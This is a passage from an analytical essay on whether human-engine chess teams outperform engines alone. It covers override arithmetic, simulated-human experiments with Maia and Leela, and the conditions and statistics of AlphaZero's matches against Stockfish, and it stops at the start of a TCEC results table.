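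Giving an engine more time or processors may also bring diminishing returns. Alex Relyea, in the American thread, argued that an engine plays little better after ten hours than after ten minutes, while a person can improve a great deal with that much time. He offered no measurements, but the number of continuations does multiply with each extra move an engine looks ahead. Adding processors therefore increases its search depth slowly, and it would need far more of them to see to the end of a 38-move manoeuvre.

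The other proposed replacement is a program that chooses between engines. Marginal Revolution argues that software now makes this choice, which was once the human's main job. Its example is a system by the researcher Zahavy and his colleagues, who combined up to ten AI decision-makers trained for different strategies, starting with AlphaZero. If one approach got stuck, the system tried another. It reportedly played better than AlphaZero alone and did better on puzzles designed to be hard for ordinary chess programs.

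This is good evidence that a program can benefit from having several styles of play. But the comparison was with AlphaZero alone, so it doesn't show that the program chooses better than a skilled person would with the same ten systems. It also doesn't test what Edwards describes a person doing, which is proposing a plan that none of the engines ranked highly.

This kind of automation matters less to Grace's argument than it may seem, because a person could also use the selecting program as a tool. The person may then add even less, but may also do very little damage.

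### Why draws hide the answer

The Spectator Australia attributes the many draws to accurate play, noting that matches between engines have fewer decisive games than matches between human champions, and that correspondence games have fewer still. From the normal starting position, a side generally loses only if it makes a serious mistake.

Suppose an engine makes such a mistake in 1% of its games, and that its opponent always exploits it. Three different partners could then produce almost the same results against a copy of that engine playing alone:

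| Effect of the human partner | Team loses | Team wins | Rating difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents half of the engine's losing mistakes | 0.5% | 1% | +2 Elo |
| Changes nothing | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Doubles the number of losing mistakes | 2% | 1% | −3 Elo |

On average over 100 games, the best of these partners, who is twice as reliable as the engine, would prevent half a loss, and the worst, who is half as reliable as the engine, would add one. Nobody could use the results of a single championship to tell these partners apart.

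In correspondence finals, human-engine teams also play only other such teams, so the results can't show whether a team plays better than an engine alone. A finalist who copied Stockfish's moves and one who spent twelve hours a day searching for plans could both draw every game.

The results do suggest a limit on how much harm a human might do. In the 33rd final, all 126 games that weren't forfeited were drawn. If the games were independent, the true chance of a decisive game was probably below about 2.4%, or 1.2% for a loss by a given side. A team that lost 1.2% of its games to an unaided engine and never won would be only about 4 Elo points weaker than the engine. This estimate assumes that another finalist with an engine exploits mistakes as reliably as an engine alone would. It also applies only to very experienced players with plenty of time.

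Human error still decides some games even there. In the 32nd final, leaving out Bock's games, a wrongly entered move and an overlooked checkmate decided two of 120 games. An engine playing its own moves would almost certainly have avoided both errors. But a counterexample to Grace requires unaided engines to have an overwhelming lead, and two errors in 120 games are far too few to give them one.

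### A test that could settle it

A fair test would match a human-engine team against the same engine playing alone, with the same software, hardware and thinking time. The games would start from unbalanced openings, in which one side has an advantage that is just enough, or not quite enough, to win. The main engine championship already uses risky, unbalanced openings to avoid long runs of draws. The team and the engine would play each opening twice, switching sides, so that both got the better position equally often.

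The choice of opening also matters because Edwards's two earlier wins relied on preparation, which a test that imposed an unfamiliar position at the start of play would exclude. The organisers could announce the openings in advance and give the team and the unaided engine the same computing time to prepare. They could also transmit some of the team's moves automatically and have the player enter the rest by hand, which would help distinguish errors of judgement from mouse slips.

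Such a test would need a lot of games. A 10-Elo advantage corresponds to an expected score of 51.44%, only 0.0144 of a point per game above equality. At a 90% draw rate, the standard deviation of one result is about 0.158. The number of games needed for the expected lead to reach the usual 95% threshold is therefore

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.158}{0.0144}\right)^2 \approx 460$$

With 460 games, a team that really was 10 Elo stronger would still have only about an even chance of passing the threshold. To give it an 80% chance, the organisers would need about 940 games, or 47 each for 20 teams. Detecting a 5-Elo lead as reliably would take about four times as many. The unbalanced openings are essential because a 10-Elo lead is impossible at a 98% draw rate, where a side that won every decisive game would lead by only 7 Elo.

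No test of this kind with current engines seems to have been published. The 2017 tournament came closer than the correspondence finals because teams and unaided engines played in the same event, but the organisers didn't equalise the engines or hardware. A match of 940 games at the Freestyle Battle's time limit could take more than 3,000 hours, though 20 teams could share the games.

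## How can a weaker player improve a stronger engine, and when does this stop?

A person can make an engine stronger only if the person is sometimes right where the engine is wrong, and somebody can recognise when this happens. This follows from simple arithmetic, although nobody has tested current teams directly. If the two partners make the same mistakes, neither can correct the other. If they make different mistakes but nobody can tell who is right, mixing their moves will usually produce play that is better than the weaker partner's and worse than the stronger partner's.

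A weaker player can meet both conditions. Such a player makes more mistakes than the engine overall, but not necessarily in the same positions.

### A model of overriding the engine

Suppose a person overrides the engine on a share f of moves and is right with probability r. A right override gains g game points on average, and a wrong one loses l. The net effect per move is

$$f\,[\,r \cdot g - (1-r) \cdot l\,]$$

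This is positive only if r is greater than l/(g + l). If a wrong override loses as much as a right one gains, the person must be right more than half the time. If l is three times g, the person must be right more than 75% of the time. The second case may be more realistic with a strong engine, because its remaining mistakes are often subtle, while a person who overrides it can blunder a piece.

For example, suppose a person overrides the engine three times in a 60-move game and is right 60% of the time. If g and l are both 0.02 points, the team gains 0.012 points a game, or about 8 Elo. If l is 0.06 instead, the team loses about 25 Elo.

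A person's success rate also depends on how often the engine errs. Suppose the person corrects half of the engine's mistakes but also wrongly overrides 1% of its good moves:

| Share of moves on which the engine errs | Right overrides per 10,000 moves | Wrong overrides per 10,000 moves | Share of overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 72% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |

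The person is equally perceptive in every row. As the engine improves, it makes fewer mistakes for the person to catch, but the person can still spoil just as many good moves. If spoiling a good move does as much harm as catching a mistake does good, the person in the last row can wrongly override at most one good move in 2,000 and still break even. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention in this situation an "asymmetric error channel".

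But a person can also choose not to override the engine. Someone who accepts its every move has a net effect of zero, apart from entry mistakes, so a weak player does serious harm only by being overconfident. This may partly explain why correspondence finalists do so little damage. Many of their overrides probably also occur in positions where several moves hold the draw, which makes both g and l close to zero.

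The formula treats each override as a separate decision. But Edwards, the correspondence champion, says he contributes long plans, and the moves of such a plan may be worthless unless he plays all of them. In that case, it makes more sense to count the whole plan as one override.

### An experiment with a simulated human

Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested both conditions using programs in place of people. The human-like player was Maia, a neural network that imitates human moves, set to a rating of 1900. Its partner was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that is modelled on AlphaZero and learned by playing against itself. Neither program searched ahead. When they chose different moves, a selector picked which one the team played.

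In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish 11, which searched to a depth of only one. The games started from 500 openings, with the team taking each side once. Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several selectors:

- A **random** selector chose either partner's move with equal probability.
- An **expert** selector scored both moves and chose the better one. This expert was another engine, Stockfish 14, rather than a person.
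- A **learned** selector was a network that saw only the position, without the two proposed moves. To train it, Shoresh and Loewenstein played out games from both moves at each disagreement and used the results to teach it which partner to trust.
- An **oracle** tried out both moves against the actual opponent, letting the better of the two partners finish each game, and then chose the move with the better result.

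The random selector scored between Maia and Leela, as expected when nobody can tell which partner is right. The table gives the other results, with scores converted into rating differences from Maia alone.

| Player or selector | Share of points | Elo difference from Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Expert, search depth 1 | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Expert, best result at any depth | 0.501 | +71 |
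| Learned selector | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Oracle | 0.799 | +310 |

The expert and learned selectors both produced synergy, but a much stronger expert was only slightly better at choosing moves. At depth 15, Stockfish 14 would have scored 0.942 playing its own moves, yet no version of it got the team far above 0.5. Shoresh and Loewenstein think this is a "curse of knowledge". The expert scores each move as if an expert would play the rest of the game, although Maia and Leela will, so it may choose a move that is excellent in theory but that neither partner can follow up.

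The learned selector avoids this problem because its training results came from games that the team finished. The network also learned something about chess, though nobody had taught it how the pieces move. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. Shoresh and Loewenstein found no sign that it was guessing the two proposed moves and judging how good they were.

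The researchers also looked for a rule that a person could use to choose between the partners. A 1982 experiment had found that machines were better at tactics and humans at positional problems, especially those involving pawn structure, but the researchers found no pattern that simple. Positions where the selector chose Maia differed only slightly from those where it chose Leela in features such as material, mobility and pawn structure. A deep network given only these features still scored 0.47, which is better than Maia alone, but a simple weighted sum of the features, once trained, chose the same partner every time. When to trust each partner seems to depend on combinations of features that are hard to put into words.

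### What happens when the engine gets stronger?

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia fixed and paired it with three successively stronger versions of Leela. They also strengthened the opponent, using Stockfish 14 at depths of 4, 7 and 10, so that Leela alone always scored close to 0.5. The expert selector was Stockfish 14 at depth 15.

When the gap in strength between the partners was smallest, both selectors still beat Leela alone, and the expert did better than the learned selector. At the two larger gaps, neither selector beat Leela alone. The override model predicts this because, as the gap widens, Maia can correct fewer of Leela's mistakes, and a selector must find those corrections among many more bad suggestions.

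The oracle still showed considerable room for improvement in the most unequal team, even though it rarely chose Maia's moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that a few of the weaker partner's decisions matter a great deal. In the model's terms, useful overrides had become rare, but some had a large gain g.

I would be cautious about treating the oracle's score as a measure of untapped human talent.

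The oracle tries both moves against the real opponent before choosing, which no player can do. This foresight would help with almost any second source of moves, so a weak engine might have helped nearly as much as Maia.

### What a simulated human leaves out

Maia predicts, without looking ahead, the move that a human player of a chosen level would make in an online game. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine versions on such games, one for each rating level from about 1100 to 1900. Most online games give each player between 3 and 10 minutes.

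Shoresh and Loewenstein found that Maia still played mostly like a human when it shared a game with Leela. It favored captures, checks and castling more than Leela did, which is a known human tendency. People also tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia played these as readily as Leela did.

Even a perfect imitation of a fast online player would be a poor substitute for a freestyle or correspondence player. Maia can't spend a week on a position, form a plan or learn its partner's weaknesses over many games. Most importantly, it can't use the engine to check an idea before overriding the engine's choice. A person who does this can discard many bad overrides, which raises r, so the experiment may underestimate real teams.

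Other simplifications make the simulated team look better than a real one. Maia doesn't get tired or drop a piece on the wrong square, and Leela played without the search that makes engines so strong. Shoresh and Loewenstein acknowledge that they tested no teams with real people. Their results show that a weaker partner can help and that helping gets harder as the gap in strength grows, but not how large a gap a skilled person could overcome.

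### When the weaker partner has to continue the engine's play

The curse of knowledge suggests that the strongest engine may not be the best partner. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this in games where each side had a strong engine and a weak partner, a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1100. In the tag-team format, a coin toss before each move decided which partner would play it, and the two could not consult. In the "hand and brain" format, the strong engine named a type of piece and Maia chose a move with it.

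One side's strong engine was always Leela, this time with search and a rating of about 3050. The other side used one of three engines designed to suit a weak partner. Tree searched ahead using Maia's predictions and evaluations. Expector chose the move or piece with the best expected result over the next few turns, given how its weak partner was likely to play. Attuned was a copy of Leela trained further on games by mixed teams.

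| Engine | Tag-team score against Leela's team | Hand-and-brain score against Leela's team | Score against Leela in ordinary chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% (tag-team version) |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |

All three beat Leela as partners but lost heavily to it on their own. Tree, which almost never took a point from Leela in ordinary chess, was the best of them at hand and brain.

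Part of this advantage came from tricking the opposing team's weak player. When Hamade and colleagues changed Expector so that it only tried to trick the opposing Maia, it scored 62.5% in the tag-team format. A version that only tried to help its own partner scored 57%, a lead of about 49 Elo. The 57% score is more relevant to teams facing an unaided engine, which has no weak partner to trick.

The engines also had to suit their partners. The score of the hand-and-brain version of Attuned fell to 37.5% when Hamade and colleagues paired it with a version of Maia that imitates 1900-rated players. Expector did better with varied partners. Its median score was 53.3% when it was paired with models of 23 individual online players, although its calculations used only a generic Maia of similar strength.

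These experiments show how to reduce the damage when a weak player must take over. They don't demonstrate synergy, because every team had to let its weak partner make decisions and no team played against Leela alone.

*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion in a study with real people. It reversed the usual roles by letting an AI assistant override a human player on a limited number of moves. If the assistant can step in only once, its best choice is the move with the highest expected result when the human plays the rest of the game. This may differ from the move that would be best if Stockfish played the rest. A model trained on 256 million positions from online games estimated those expected results.

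In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, this kind of assistance significantly improved the results of low- and mid-skilled players. For highly skilled players, it did about as well as Stockfish's choices. This is evidence of augmentation, since the experiment compared how well people play with different kinds of help.

A freestyle player who can consult the engine on every move has less need for such a partner, since the engine will also be there for the next move. The design matters more when the person has to act alone between consultations. For Grace's argument, this means the gap between an agent and a person with tools depends partly on whether anyone designs the tools for people. Someone who is just given the strongest agent's recommendations may miss part of the possible benefit.

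### Does the human role move to supervision?

Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that better engines change where a person can help. They propose a "dynamic complementarity boundary" between the tasks on which a team achieves synergy and those on which it doesn't. As engines improve, the team stops achieving synergy in choosing moves, but a person may still add something by selecting, configuring and supervising the engines.

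This is a plausible reading of chess history, but Ciancarini and Pareschi did not test it. They developed the idea after mapping the research and say its usefulness has yet to be evaluated. Their main evidence is the finding by Krakowski and colleagues that success in team and engine tournaments depends on skills other than ordinary chess ability.

Krakowski and colleagues explain that finding with a theory from business research that only scarce resources give a lasting advantage. Anyone can copy an engine at almost no cost, so owning one doesn't set a competitor apart. Skill in working with engines is harder to copy, so it helps determine who wins.

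But a skill can determine who wins without adding much strength. If all entrants adjusted their engines by hand, the best might gain 5 Elo over the standard settings while the worst lost 20. Skill at configuration would then predict the results very well, even though most entrants might have done better to leave the settings alone. Measuring the value of the human role would require comparing hand-configured engines with automatically configured ones.

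### Would that role last?

In chess, configuring an engine well probably doesn't give a player an advantage in playing strength for long. An opening book is a file and a good set of parameters is a list of numbers, so competitors can copy both once they get hold of them. Like the engines themselves, these products of configuration don't stay scarce, and only the ability to find the next improvement does.

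Much of that work is also easy to automate, because a program can try a new setting over thousands of games and count the results. Shoresh and Loewenstein's selector, for example, learned from game results alone which team member to follow. In the equal team, it did better than a far stronger chess player acting as selector.

The same experiment gives some reason to expect the change to be gradual. The learned selector worked for one pair of partners against one opponent, and Shoresh and Loewenstein leave open how to build one that adapts to new partners. The learned selector also failed when the gap between the partners became large. A person who has worked with many engines might adjust to a new one faster than a program would, but neither study tested this.

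The override model also applies when a person chooses an engine's settings instead of its moves. Someone who rejects an automatic tuner's recommendation has to be right often enough to make up for their mistakes. The person may keep an advantage for longer with settings, because a player makes far fewer decisions about them than about moves, and each takes many games to evaluate. But useful corrections still become rarer as the tuner improves.

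Ciancarini and Pareschi's list of remaining roles also includes setting objectives, handling exceptions and governance. Chess offers little evidence about setting objectives because the rules already fix the objective. People handle exceptions when, for example, they notice that a program has crashed, but another program could monitor for many of these faults. In governance, a person may keep the authority to stop or replace an engine even if using it never wins a game, so we can't decide whether people should have that authority by comparing playing strength.

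The size of an agent's lead depends less on whether the person keeps a useful role than on whether they know when to defer, because deferring to a strong engine is enough to keep synergy close to zero.

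## What did AlphaZero's matches against Stockfish measure?

The matches measured how much stronger AlphaZero was than Stockfish. AlphaZero led by about 100 Elo in 2017, and by about 52 Elo in a longer and fairer match that DeepMind published in 2018. Nobody tested AlphaZero against a human with an engine, so the results don't measure what a human and an engine gain by working together.

### How Stockfish 8 chose a move

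Stockfish 8 was a classical engine. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the preprint that announced AlphaZero, describe how it worked:

1. The program builds a tree of possible continuations: its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on.
2. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches. People had chosen the features that count, such as material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety, and had set a weight for each, partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. The score is the weighted sum of the features.
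3. This sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a queen and is about to lose its own. The program therefore plays out pending captures before it scores a position.
4. It works back up the tree, taking the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Programmers call this minimax.

Alpha-beta search gives the same answer as minimax with much less work. Suppose White has a move that guarantees a score of +0.3. While examining a second move, the program finds a reply for Black that brings the score down to −1. It can drop the second move immediately, because Black's other replies can't make that move any better for White.

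The saving from alpha-beta depends on examining good moves first. If every position had 35 legal moves, there would be about 1.8 billion possible sequences of three moves by each side. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta would need to score only about 86,000 of the resulting positions. Stockfish used shallow searches to find a good order for deeper ones. It also used rules of thumb to cut unpromising moves, which saved more time but could occasionally discard a good move.

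### How AlphaZero chose a move

AlphaZero replaced the list of features with a deep neural network, which takes a position s and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The first output, **p**, gives a probability for each move. The second, v, estimates the result of the game, from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). θ is the set of numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

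The network guides a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows a path down the tree. At each step it favours moves that it has tried less often, that the network considers probable, and that have led to good positions so far.
2. When it reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network there to get **p** and v.
3. It uses v to update the average value of every move along the path.
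4. It repeats this until its time runs out, then plays the move it has tried most often.

For example, the network might give a natural capture a probability of 60% and a strange sacrifice 2%. Most of the early paths then include the capture. If the few that include the sacrifice reach good positions, the sacrifice's average rises and the program explores more paths that include it.

The averaging matters because the network makes mistakes. Minimax passes the most extreme score up the tree, so a single badly overrated position can change the program's choice. In an average over thousands of positions, many of the errors cancel out.

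DeepMind trained the network on games that AlphaZero played against itself, starting from random play. After each game, the training procedure adjusted θ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is the actual result and **π** is the share of the search that each move received. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pulls the network's first guess towards the moves searched most, so the next search starts from a better guess. The third keeps the numbers in θ small.

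AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours and 44 million games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, in test games played at one second per move. DeepMind generated the training games on 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips built for neural networks, so the famous four hours amounted to 20,000 chip-hours.

In the 2017 match, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. ChessBase (2017) described Stockfish's computer as nearly 900 times faster, which is misleading. AlphaZero evaluated positions with a deep network, which takes far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's method of adding up a list of features. The position counts show how selective AlphaZero's search was, but not how much computing each side used.

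ChessBase also illustrated what AlphaZero's selectivity could achieve with a position from the match. Houdini 6.02, another classical engine, searched the position for an hour at nine million positions a second and didn't find the bishop move that AlphaZero had played in its one minute. ChessBase picked the position because the move was so striking, so it isn't a fair sample of the two methods.

### The 100 games of 2017

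DeepMind ran Stockfish 8 with 64 threads, or parallel search processes, and 1 GB of memory to store positions it had already analysed. AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Each program had one minute per move, and neither could calculate during the other's turn.

| AlphaZero's colour | Won | Drawn | Lost | AlphaZero's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 | 25 | 0 | 75% |
| Black | 3 | 47 | 0 | 53% |
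| Both | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64% |

A score of 64% corresponds to a lead of

$$400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.64}{0.36} \approx 100 \text{ Elo}$$

The standard deviation of a single result was about 0.22, so the standard error over 100 games was about 0.022. The 95% interval runs from 59.6% to 68.4%, or roughly 67 to 134 Elo. (The rating formula in the preprint has e where the usual scale has 10. Applied as printed, it would turn the same score into 230 points.)

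The true interval is probably wider because the games weren't fully independent. DeepMind published ten of them, all AlphaZero wins, and two of those ten reached the same position after White's 16th move. Stockfish then played a different reply in each and lost both.

The 2017 preprint also includes a less famous set of games, which gives a better sample of positions than the match that made the news. AlphaZero played Stockfish 100 times from each of the 12 most popular human openings. It won 290 of these 1,200 games, drew 886 and lost 24, whereas it lost none in the famous match. Its score of 61.1% is a lead of about 78 Elo, with an interval of roughly 69 to 88.

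The lead also varied widely by opening. In the French Defence, AlphaZero scored 71.5%, equivalent to a lead of 160 Elo. In one line of the Sicilian Defence, it scored 55.5%, equivalent to 38 Elo. When it played Black in that line, it won three games and lost seven.

### Objections to the first match

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, told Chess.com that the results were "not particularly meaningful" because of the time limit and Stockfish's settings. Pineta reposted his comments in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*.

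His first complaint was that the programs had a fixed one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it identify critical moments and spend extra time on them, and the fixed limit made that work useless. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quoted another critic, Collados, who called the choice odd because most competitions give each player a total time for the whole game.

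Memory was probably a more serious problem. An engine often reaches the same position by different orders of moves, so it stores earlier results in a hash table to avoid repeating the analysis. Stockfish's threads also shared their findings through this table. The table was 1 GB, which Linscott, who worked on Stockfish, called "far too low" in *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*. He estimated that at 70 million positions a second and 10 bytes each, Stockfish would overwrite the table about once a second. It had a minute for each move, so it would have overwritten most of its earlier results long before it chose a move.

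Romstad also pointed out that the Stockfish version was a year old and that 64 threads was an unusual setting. Chess for All Ages (2018), a chess blog, listed two more complaints from an online discussion, that Stockfish had no opening book and that it had no endgame tablebases, which give the best move in every position with only a few pieces left. The blogger wasn't sure that either complaint was true. Silver and colleagues describe a typical engine as having an opening book and tablebases, but mention neither among the match settings.

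An opening book could have affected the results. Without one, an engine has to work out its opening moves again in every game and may play the same bad line twice, as Stockfish seems to have done in the two published games.

The hardware was also hard to compare. Romstad called the match "apples to orangutans", and a participant in the forum thread *Reactions about AlphaZero from top GMs* quoted the remark with approval. Another participant, Laskos, thought it silly to complain about time limits after a 28–0 result. That reply is fair if the handicaps were small, but nobody had measured them.

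### The 1,000 games published in 2018

DeepMind then ran a much larger test, published in *Science* as *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). Stockfish's settings now followed those of the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which Stockfish had won. The paper's main text doesn't give the size of the hash table. That figure comes from *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) and matches the one on the Chessprogramming wiki.

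| Condition | 2017 match | Main 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's results | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish version | 8 | 8 |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 threads on 44 cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| Endgame tablebases | not stated | yes |
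| Opening book | not stated | none, but tested separately |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 cores |

AlphaZero scored 574.5 points out of 1,000, a lead of about 52 Elo. The 95% interval is narrow, roughly 44 to 60 Elo, because there were so many games. *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (Albert Silver, 2018) puts the lead at 104 Elo, twice what the score implies. The Chessprogramming wiki lists the 1,000 games as played against several versions of Stockfish, but the *Science* paper reports that all of them were against the 2016 champion and that the newer versions played in additional matches.

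The new conditions dealt with the complaint about time. Stockfish could now vary how much of its three hours it used on each move, while AlphaZero followed a crude rule of using a twentieth of its remaining time. The larger hash table also removed most of the memory problem. Linscott estimated that Stockfish could run for nearly a minute before it had to overwrite the table.

To address the complaint that Stockfish 8 was an old version, DeepMind ran an extra match against the newest development version, dated 13 January 2018. Pete reports that the results were virtually identical to those against Stockfish 8. McGourty (2018) noted in *AlphaZero really is that good* that Stockfish 10, which came out shortly before the paper, might have done better.

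AlphaZero also won when Stockfish had a strong opening book and AlphaZero had none. The book seemed to help Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games with White. But because the book's moves were fixed, Silver and colleagues added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid duplicate games, and they say this made AlphaZero lose more games. The book therefore helped Stockfish less than the results suggest.

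In another match, the programs had to start from the openings of the 2016 TCEC championship. Many of these favour one side, so both programs lost more games, but AlphaZero again won convincingly. *AlphaZero Match Conditions* (Chess for All Ages, 2019) reproduced comments by Matthew Lai, an AlphaZero co-author, on why DeepMind reported both kinds of match. He said that games from the normal starting position were "more scientifically pure", and that the TCEC openings showed AlphaZero could handle positions it wouldn't have chosen.

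Hardware is the hardest objection to settle, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero was built for them. Silver and colleagues say that one of the TPUs runs a network about as fast as an Nvidia Titan V graphics card, but that the two designs aren't directly comparable. Albert Silver compared the Titan V to a consumer card that then cost $1,200. AlphaZero also had 44 cores, but Lai, writing as matthewlai in *Alphazero news* (2018), said they were there only because the machine had them.

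The best evidence about hardware comes from games in which DeepMind cut AlphaZero's time while Stockfish kept its full three hours. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of the time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Cutting a program's time to a tenth is roughly like running it on a machine a tenth as fast. So if unequal hardware explained AlphaZero's lead, its machine must have been more than ten times as powerful as Stockfish's. This seems unlikely, though there is no agreed way to compare the two machines.

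The remaining complaint was that DeepMind chose the settings and ran every game itself. In *Alphazero news* (2018), Daniel Shawul wanted the company to release the program and its networks so that anyone could test them. Lai replied that AlphaZero was too closely tied to Google's internal systems, and that the published algorithms were enough for others to reproduce the work. DeepMind did release 210 of the chess games this time, including draws and losses.

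### Was either lead "radical"?

Neither of AlphaZero's leads over Stockfish was radical when measured by share of points. Stockfish took 36% of the points in 2017 and nearly 43% in 2018. Both leads were far smaller than a 400 Elo lead, which is itself only debatably radical.

Chess.com's first report, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, put Stockfish's rating above 3400, while the best human players were rated in the 2800s. These ratings come from separate pools, but they suggest that both programs were much further ahead of an unaided human than AlphaZero was ahead of Stockfish.

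Although AlphaZero's lead was modest, the commenter was right that it won "fairly decisively", in the sense that the result leaves almost no doubt about which program was stronger. The 2018 score is more than 12 standard errors above 50%, and AlphaZero won 155 of the 161 games that didn't end in a draw.

The number of draws is the main reason to take AlphaZero's lead more seriously. Winning all 161 decisive games would have raised the lead only from 52 Elo to 56, so a much larger lead would have required winning games that Stockfish drew. Perhaps no player could have won many of those, in which case AlphaZero was already close to the largest lead possible against Stockfish 8. But a better player might have won a good number of them, and we can't tell from the match which is true.

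The rise in the share of draws, from 72% to 84%, may also explain part of the fall from 100 Elo to 52. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the two intervals don't overlap. In 2018, Stockfish had better settings, both programs had more time, and DeepMind had trained a new version of AlphaZero. The figures don't show how much each change contributed.

AlphaZero had a large lead in speed, matching Stockfish with between a thirtieth and a tenth of the time. An agent with that advantage could be formidable wherever the fastest competitor takes everything. In long games of chess, though, the same advantage was worth about seven extra points per hundred games. For the slow, important work that Grace has in mind, the quality of the result seems a better guide than speed.

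### Learning, search and hardware

AlphaZero differed from Stockfish in at least three ways, although the commenter presented the match as AI against non-AI. AlphaZero had a learned evaluation, used a different kind of search and ran on different chips. A single match between them can't show how much each difference mattered.

Learning alone had not been enough to make earlier chess programs as strong as the best engines. Silver and colleagues list several that combined a learned evaluation with alpha-beta search. One of them, Lai's Giraffe, played about as well as an international master, far below the best engines. Programs that used Monte Carlo tree search without a deep network were also much weaker than alpha-beta programs. AlphaZero succeeded because it combined a learned deep network with Monte Carlo tree search and ran on hardware fast enough for a large network.

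The match also does not show that alpha-beta search was obsolete. Silver and colleagues thought some of Stockfish's techniques might improve AlphaZero, and Stockfish later added a neural network but kept alpha-beta search.

Before the matches, strong players and programmers had shaped Stockfish's features, and DeepMind's researchers had designed AlphaZero's network, search and training. Once a game started, no person chose a move for either program.

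### The missing team

AlphaZero's opponents in these tests were all programs. In chess they were Stockfish 8, a newer version of Stockfish, and a version with an opening book. DeepMind's summary of the work, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), lists no match against a person, with or without an engine's help. Outsiders could not arrange one because DeepMind did not release the program.

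Going by the fairer test, AlphaZero's lead over a team using Stockfish would have been about 52 Elo minus the team's synergy. Nobody measured that synergy, but earlier results allow a rough guess:

| Effect of the human on Stockfish 8 | AlphaZero's lead over the team |
|---|---|
| Adds 30 to 40 Elo, as teams seemed to in early 2014 | about 12 to 22 Elo |
| Changes nothing | 52 Elo |
| Costs 50 Elo | 102 Elo |
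| Costs 348 Elo | 400 Elo |

The first row is optimistic because it uses an uncertain estimate from weaker engines. For AlphaZero's lead over the team to be arguably overwhelming, as in the last row, the human would have to weaken the team so much that it scored only about 12% against Stockfish playing alone. No results from experienced teams are close to that bad, and at three hours a game they would have had more time than in the Freestyle Battle.

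A human working with an engine might have been more useful than usual against AlphaZero. In DeepMind's summary, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of AlphaZero's games, says that traditional engines "can drift" in positions with no concrete solution to calculate. He thought AlphaZero was at its best in those positions. These are also the positions where Edwards and other correspondence players believe a person can give an engine direction.

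But a person could have helped in those positions only by finding better plans than Stockfish's, under pressure from a program that excelled at them. A more direct remedy for a team would have been to use AlphaZero or an engine like it, but the public had access to neither in December 2017.

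## How long did AlphaZero's lead over publicly available engines last?

From December 2017, the public waited about four months for a weak engine like AlphaZero, and probably between one and three years for one as strong as AlphaZero. The estimate is rough because DeepMind never published a match between AlphaZero and any later engine. The wait matters because Grace's argument assumes that people keep getting tool versions of new AI capabilities.

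### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but did not release the program. Volunteers used the method to build the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero. They did not have DeepMind's thousands of TPUs, so they generated the training games on their own computers. According to Lichess' *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, Leela had played 7.5 million games against itself by 22 April 2018. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games, and at its average pace DeepMind's hardware would have generated 7.5 million in about an hour and a half.

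Leela was already too strong for a grandmaster in fast games. Andrew Tang, known for his skill at very short time limits, scored 4 points in 44 games that spring, while Leela ran on a single consumer graphics card. He lost all six games in which he had at least five minutes. His only win came in a game with 15 seconds a side, after Leela spent less than a tenth of a second on a move that lost its queen. The network had assigned that move a probability of 90% and Tang's winning reply 10%. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second of search would have prevented the blunder.

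The table shows some of the 100-game finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which give a better idea of how quickly Leela caught up with Stockfish. Except for season 17, the results come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* (2026). The last column shows the rating differences calculated from the scores with the usual formula.

| Season | Final ended | Winner and runner-up | Score | Winner's lead |
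|---|---|---|---|---|
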